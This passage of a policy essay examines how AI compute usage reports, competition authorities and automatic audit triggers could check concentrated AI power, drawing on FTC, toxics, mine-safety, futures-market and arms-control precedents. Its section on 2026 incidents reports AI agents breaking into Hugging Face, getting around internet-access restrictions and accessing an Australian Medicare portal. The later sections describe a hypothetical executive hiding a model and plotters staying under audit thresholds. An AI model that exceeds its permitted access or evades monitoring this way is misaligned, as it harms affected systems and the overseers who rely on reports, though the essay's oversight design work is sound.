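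The report would also show whether Larkfield had stopped selling its best model. Suppose its drug subsidiary has used a new model since January, while other drug companies can buy only last year's. If Larkfield then tried to buy a robot manufacturer, the authority could cite the drug business as evidence that Larkfield might withhold its best model from other robot manufacturers too. It could oppose the purchase, or allow it only if Larkfield sold them the same model. Without a merger, the authority would have a harder case, because American courts rarely order even a monopolist to supply its rivals, and a developer may have good reasons to withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

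Finally, the authority could learn who gets priority when compute is scarce. If Larkfield cut capacity by 60 per cent for every customer except a company that owned shares in Larkfield, the authority could demand the contracts and check for illegal exclusive terms. Other countries would find this information useful too. German officials could check whether German manufacturers got the same models as American ones on the same date. For these checks, the report would need an extra field for exclusive rights, guaranteed capacity and large discounts.

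### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has already collected some of this information. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to provide documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used a power that lets it study how companies do business without bringing a case against them.

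FTC staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to public sources compiled by the staff, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Much of the money would return to the investors, because the developers had promised to spend billions on the investors' cloud services. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google.

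The confidential documents included terms that sales figures would not show. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not sell a new model directly before offering it there. This term protects the partner's customers but does not stop the developer from using a better model internally. At least one cloud company could see its partner's revenue and number of customers, even though all three cloud companies also develop AI that may compete with their partners'. One of the cloud companies planned to train its own models on its partner's output.

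The FTC also learned who got chips during a shortage. One cloud company wrote that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" who got steep discounts, and that this encouraged hoarding. In 2023, a cloud company reported internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods but couldn't sign long contracts. If usage reports included contract terms, an authority could see such problems every quarter.

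The FTC's staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they left the effect on competition for a fuller investigation. They also blacked out many names and details, so readers often can't tell which partnership a finding concerns. The companies' evidence ends in September 2024, and spending has grown a lot since then. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was $9.9 billion, more than the combined minimum it had promised Amazon and Google over several years. Ownership of compute has also become more concentrated, and the three investors in the study are among the five companies that own most of it.

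### Could disclosure help companies raise prices?

Publishing information about competitors can backfire. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual companies charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Sellers had public list prices but gave large secret discounts. The authority hoped buyers would use the figures to find better deals.

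*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices instead rose by 15 to 20 per cent in less than a year, while inflation was 1 to 2 per cent. Around Aarhus, prices jumped by 20 to 25 per cent between April and July 1994. Companies there had charged up to 30 per cent more or less than the average, and that gap shrank to between 2 and 4 per cent. The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996.

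A secret discount can win a customer before rivals respond. When discounts are public, rivals can match them, so a company gains little by offering one. Companies can then keep prices high without meeting to agree on them.

Albaek and colleagues considered whether a recovery in construction could explain the rise. Concrete production grew by almost 20 per cent in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level. In 1987, when production was more than 50 per cent higher than in 1994, plants had used only about 41 per cent of their capacity. Wages and energy prices barely changed, and cement became cheaper. The study had no data from regions without publication or from the years before it, so it doesn't prove that publication caused the rise. But the timing and the disappearance of the largest discounts make publication the most likely explanation.

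AI models are less alike than concrete of the same grade, and developers replace them every few months, so it would be harder for companies to settle on a common price. But few companies sell the strongest models. The risk also varies between the items in a report:

| Item | What rivals could do with it | Suitable recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts and other contract terms | Match every offer | Competition authority |
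| Compute or tokens for each customer | See who won a contract, and estimate the price if they know the payment | Auditors and competition authority |
| Unused or planned capacity | Judge whether a competitor could expand and take their customers | Competition authority |
| Total compute for customers | Combine it with revenue to estimate average income per chip | Public, after a delay and in broad ranges |
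| Safeguards and human review | Little that would affect prices | Public |

A short delay may not be enough. The Danish authority typically published its figures three months late, and the publication schedule proposed earlier would set about the same delay for figures on how a developer divides its compute. It would be safer to publish the compute used to serve customers in broad ranges, because rivals could not use them to detect a small price cut.

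Secrecy doesn't remove the problem either. In the partnerships the FTC studied, a cloud company could sometimes see a competing developer's sales data when the public and other competitors could not. If the competition authority had the same data, it could at least look for prices that moved together.

Some coordination among the leading developers could be desirable, such as an agreement to slow down together. But they could also use the same figures to hold back capacity and keep prices high. An authority would have to check whether they were limiting risky research or the supply of ordinary AI services.

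### Would anyone need a report to notice?

Nobody would need a usage report to see that a company or country was becoming economically dominant. A company that produced 1 per cent of world output would already be far bigger than any company today, and its accounts, data centres and effect on electricity prices would be hard to miss. By the end of the fourth year in the growth example, it would produce about 12 per cent of world output. A country's growth would appear in trade and national income statistics.

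Reports would be more useful before then. At the same rates of growth, a company would take almost five years to go from 0.05 to 1 per cent of world output. For much of that time it could look like an ordinary successful technology company, especially if it kept its best AI for itself and its market share fell. The FTC took a year to collect and publish its findings on three partnerships. An authority that already had quarterly figures could skip part of that work.

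But the FTC demanded such information without needing a new reporting law. Its experience suggests that information is only part of what an authority needs. Two of its commissioners supported the release of the staff report only in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Seven months later, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Troutman, described the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain. A government that relied on AI companies for tax revenue or to run its ministries would have even more reason to hesitate.

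Legislators could make it harder for a competition authority to do nothing by deciding in advance which figures would require an investigation. For example, the law could require one if a developer kept more than 75 per cent of its inference compute for itself for two quarters in a row while withholding its best model from customers. Larkfield, at 80 per cent, would meet the first condition. The authority might still find a harmless explanation, but it would have to publish its reasons for closing the case.

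## When does disclosure lead anyone to act?

Most disclosure laws don't require anyone to investigate when a figure passes a set level. They rely on readers to respond and on companies to care about that response. Experience with pollution, mining and futures markets suggests that disclosure works best when readers already have to make a decision that matters to the company.

### How published facts change behaviour

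*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines eighteen "targeted transparency" policies, such as food labels and school report cards, and concludes that such policies are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) explains why. Users have to notice the new information a law produces and change what they do. The organisation that disclosed it then has to notice the change and respond in a way that serves the law's purpose.

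People have little time, so they mostly ignore information that doesn't fit the way they already make decisions. In 1997 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, where customers see it while deciding where to eat. Restaurants with high grades earned more, those with a C earned less, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Reports on hospital safety had much less effect. Few patients knew about them, and many could not choose their hospital.

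Fung and colleagues rate three of eight American policies as highly effective, three as moderately effective and two as ineffective. One successful policy requires banks to disclose their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and area. Campaigners used the figures to pressure banks, and regulators consider them when a bank asks to merge with another. One ineffective policy requires employers to give workers 60 days' notice of a large plant closure. The notice rarely changes the employer's decision, and it leaves workers little time to find another job.

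A usage report would be like the closure notice if legislators could only read it, but more like the mortgage figures if an agency had to consider it before approving a developer's merger or large government contract. Ordinary customers are unlikely to choose a chatbot by how its developer divides its internal compute, so most of the pressure would have to come from institutions.

Companies sometimes respond to disclosure rules before any figures are published. Some American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first reports on it came out. This supports Forethought's hope that visibility would deter some misuse, although these companies expected criticism from people they could not control.

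### Toxic chemicals

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) in 1986, after a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis* covers more than 21,000 facilities and reports that releases fell by 54 per cent over 25 years, while the US economy grew by 75 per cent. Releases rose by about 10 per cent between 2021 and 2023 but were still 21 per cent lower than in 2014 (Borst, 2025, *EPA*).

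Disclosure may not have caused the whole fall, because stricter laws and cleaner technology could also have reduced pollution. The factories also reported the figures themselves. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with EPA monitor readings and found that large reported drops did not always match the drops in measured pollution.

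They also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many collections of measurements, about 30 per cent of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. The reported numbers for lead and nitric acid did not follow this pattern, which suggests that factories were not estimating those emissions accurately. An auditor could try a similar test on a developer's compute figures, though an unusual pattern would only be a reason to look further.

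Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. The news organisation ProPublica found figures in the inventory that appeared to show flagrant misconduct, then discovered that they were false. The figures were publicly available on the EPA's website but had led to no public outcry or enforcement action.

Home buyers and renters have mostly ignored the inventory, and Fung and colleagues cite research that found no effect on house prices. Officials have used it much more. The Government Accountability Office's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) found that nearly every part of the EPA relied on the data. The tax authority already had the power to collect a tax on chemicals that harm the ozone layer, and it used the inventory to enforce that tax by identifying companies that released the chemicals.

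The choice of measure affected how companies responded. Newspapers ranked the "worst polluters" by total pounds released, which encouraged managers to reduce the total even if they released just as much of the most dangerous chemicals. If the public judged AI developers only by how much compute they used internally, measured in H100-equivalents, Larkfield could improve its figure by cutting harmless work while its chief executive kept sole use of the best model.

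### Mine safety

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) requires the record to cover specified violations, penalties, legal actions and deaths. When an inspector finds an imminent danger, an American company must file a separate notice within four business days.

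The mine safety agency had been publishing the same information on its website since 2000, usually within 24 hours of an inspection. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, could therefore test whether it mattered where the information appeared. They compared mines whose owners had to follow the new rule with other mines. At the mines under the rule, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, relative to the others.

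This is better evidence than the fall in toxic releases because it has a comparison group. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends before the rule and had responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that applied to both. Improving safety also lowered productivity in coal mines, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

Investors may have been part of the reason. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.41 per cent around an imminent-danger notice, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that aimed to invest responsibly. The financial reports also combined the records of all a company's mines, which made it harder for senior managers to claim they did not know about the problems.

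Publicly traded AI developers could include usage figures in their quarterly accounts in the same way, but investors might not respond as they did with mines. A dangerous mine may face fines or closure. A developer that keeps more compute for itself may be preparing a profitable product, so its shares could rise on news that should worry legislators.

### Large traders in futures markets

The closest parallel to a usage report comes from futures markets, where people agree now on a price for goods to be delivered later. Someone who holds enough contracts can move prices for everyone else, so the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), collects daily reports on who holds contracts and how many they hold.

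Brokers and clearing firms report every customer whose position reaches a certain level, which ranges from 25 contracts to more than 1,000 depending on the market. Once a customer reaches that level for one delivery month, the firm must report the customer's positions for every month in that commodity. The reports usually cover 70 to 90 per cent of open contracts.

Traders can spread their contracts across several brokers, so the CFTC requires forms that identify who controls each account, and adds related accounts together. It also compares firms' reports of large traders with totals from the exchanges. If a firm has a very large total but reports few large traders, the CFTC asks the exchange about it. The public sees only weekly totals. MFA (2026), an investment-fund trade association, says that before publication officials run automated checks, ask firms about discrepancies and review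 trader classifications.

Much of this design would work for compute. Cloud companies would take the place of brokers, and H100-equivalents would take the place of contracts. A form naming who controls each account would help an agency notice when several of Larkfield's departments answered to one person.

The collapse of the hedge fund Amaranth in 2006 shows that a regulator may achieve little with good reports if they cover only part of a market. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007) found that Amaranth had dominated trading in American natural gas that year. The CFTC's reporting level for gas was 200 contracts. NYMEX, the main regulated exchange, reviewed any trader holding more than 12,000 contracts for delivery in a single month. When NYMEX told Amaranth to cut its holdings for September delivery on 8 August, the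 fund held about 60,000 of those contracts on the exchange, five times the review level.

Amaranth cut its position on NYMEX and rebuilt it on ICE, an electronic exchange with no position limits and no routine government oversight. By the end of August it held nearly 100,000 September contracts, mostly on ICE. When colleagues discussed a possible CFTC inquiry, one trader wrote, "Until they monitor swaps no big deal," referring to the type of contract traded on ICE. The fund collapsed in September after losing more than $2 billion.

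The subcommittee disagreed with some observers who thought this proved that markets worked because a reckless trader had failed without bringing down others. Utilities had already bought gas for the winter at inflated prices and passed much of the cost on to households. The subcommittee also found that the CFTC had outdated technology, a shrinking staff and a flat budget. NYMEX could order a trader above its review level to reduce its positions, but it did not have to, and it waited until August to do so.

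Congress closed part of the gap in 2008. According to the CFTC (2008), the new law let the agency require large-trader reports and position limits for important contracts on exchanges like ICE. Jickling (2008) notes in *The Enron Loophole* that the law did not cover energy swaps that two parties negotiated directly. A compute rule would leave the same kind of gap if it covered rented chips but not chips a developer owns, or if it covered only some cloud companies.

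### Biological and chemical weapons

Arms control is a test of whether declarations work when governments may want to lie. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have been expected to file yearly declarations on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many don't.

The Soviet Union filed declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention but left out a vast secret weapons programme, and the treaty gave other countries no right to send inspectors. Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the programme when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

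Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, must declare their stocks and factories to an organisation that inspects them. By July 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspection has been less successful with weapons that governments did not declare. Syria joined in 2013, but inspectors found gaps in its declaration, and sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

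Any member of the treaty can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. In the treaty's first 25 years, no government did. A demand is a public accusation, so a government may decide that it would harm diplomatic relations too much. If a rule had required an inspection whenever certain evidence appeared, no government would have had to make the accusation.

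### Two AI incidents in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. The reports let outsiders examine the causes in some detail, but OpenAI itself had taken most of the early action. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

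The political response was quick but produced little that was binding. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. The White House accord at the end of that month was voluntary. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the disclosure didn't prompt it.

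OpenAI's first pause did not end the problem. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These costly decisions suggest that disclosure and repeated failures can change a developer's plans, but OpenAI decided when each pause would begin and what would end it.

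In Australia, the information took much longer to arrive. AI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, two to four months later. Until then, the government could not open an inquiry, warn anyone affected or preserve its own records of the access.

Shorter legal deadlines might not have solved this. California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline generally start when a developer learns of an incident, so a developer that doesn't detect an incident has no deadline to meet. Both states also have developers report to state officials, so a foreign government whose systems were affected would need its own right to be told.

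Both incidents were easier to discover than a misuse of power inside a company might be, because the access could leave traces in Hugging Face's and the Australian government's own systems. If Larkfield's chief executive used an unreleased model to plan a takeover, there might be no outside victim to notice until the plan was under way.

### What a recipient needs

Whoever receives a usage report needs the power to act on it, preferably in a way the developer can't easily avoid. Bank regulators had that power when they considered mergers, but NYMEX lost it once Amaranth could trade elsewhere. For AI, an agency could have the power to enter a data centre, order a company to preserve its logs, or ask a court to freeze a project.

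Disclosure also needs enough people who understand the data. The false figures that ProPublica found were already public, but publishing them had not led anyone to correct them. The CFTC's automated checks and account forms help its staff find the entries that matter. Longview Philanthropy has offered to fund research and training for watchdogs such as inspectors general and legislative oversight committees. A committee that received Larkfield's report would need at least one analyst who knew why training and inference are hard to separate.

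How quickly disclosure leads to action depends partly on whether someone must first decide to act. A mining company that receives an imminent-danger order can't wait until its next quarterly report to disclose it. But a legislator who receives a worrying figure may spend weeks arguing about whether it is high. Setting a threshold in advance lets people have that argument before they know which company or official will exceed it.

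### An automatic audit

For Larkfield, a law could set these triggers:

| What the logs show | Automatic response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A model that isn't in the capability report | Auditor examines the model and asks who approved it | 24 hours |
| One office has sole use of an unreleased model and more than 5% of internal inference | Auditor checks its jobs and interviews staff | 3 days |
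| Any user's share of internal inference rises by at least 10 percentage points in a month | Developer explains; auditor tests a sample of jobs | 7 days |
| Developer refuses access or can't explain the use | All trusted recipients get the full report; the user's compute can't increase until a court or regulator rules | Immediately |

If the chief executive's office were the only user of Larkfield's newest model, its 10 per cent share would start an audit. If the office turned out to be testing the model for safety, the audit would end. Starting the audit would require only a reason for somebody independent to look, not proof of a bad motive.

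Against the earlier plot to hide a model under the label "AI research", the third trigger would fire only in the fifth month, when that label's share first rose. By then about 225,000 copies would already be running. The first trigger could fire in the first month, unless the executives had given the model a false name.

Plotters could try to stay just below a published threshold. An office with 4,900 H100-equivalents would be under the 5 per cent threshold but could still run about 37,000 copies of a model. The auditor should therefore add together accounts that the same person controls, as the CFTC does, and examine some users at random, however little compute they use.

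False alarms would be manageable if they were rare. Suppose ten developers each had ten internal users, and software checked every user weekly, making 5,200 checks a year. If 1 per cent set off an audit for innocent reasons, the 52 audits, at ten working days each, would take 520 days of work, or between two and three full-time auditors. The 1 per cent is a guess. A trial year in which triggers led only to questions would provide a better figure before any trigger could limit a company's compute.

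Triggers could apply to governments too. Longview Philanthropy wants companies or regulators to work out "red lines" for the systems that companies provide to governments, with triggers the public can see. For example, a company could commit to notify legislators of both parties whenever an agency asked for a model without its usual safeguards.

### Could powerful people cancel the duty?

The people whom a reporting duty restrains may have the power to remove it. Congress created the gap that Amaranth used when it exempted electronic energy exchanges in 2000, at the request of Enron and others. The 2023 executive order's reporting rules for AI ended when a new president revoked the order.

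Officials can also weaken a disclosure duty without repealing it. In December 2006 the EPA raised the threshold for detailed factory reports on most toxic releases from 500 to 2,000 pounds. The White House budget office had pressed it to reduce paperwork by the end of the year. The EPA said the change would affect less than 1 per cent of the pounds reported nationally. GAO calculated that more than 3,500 facilities could stop filing detailed reports, and that some states could lose up to a third of theirs. The estimated saving for industry was about $6 million a year, a figure GAO thought was probably too high.

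Raising Larkfield's trigger from 5 to 20 per cent could be just as effective. The rule would still cover most of its compute, but not the chief executive's office.

Many people used the inventory, and the attorneys general of 12 states were among those who warned against the change. Congress restored the old requirements in 2009. A usage report would probably also have more defenders if several agencies, courts and legislative committees used it for routine work before any crisis.

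Legislators could also slow cancellation by writing the trigger levels into the statute, so that an agency could not raise them alone, and by delaying any change for a year. Audits already under way would continue under the old rule. If California, New York and the EU each had their own duty, a company or president would have to defeat all three, although a federal law could override the two states' laws.

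People could learn something even from a successful repeal of the reporting duty, because anyone who ended it just after exceeding a trigger would have to do so in public. Employees, rival companies and voters could then ask why, but this would help only while they could still strike, sue or vote. A ruler who already controlled the courts and the armed forces could cancel the reports and ignore the questions.
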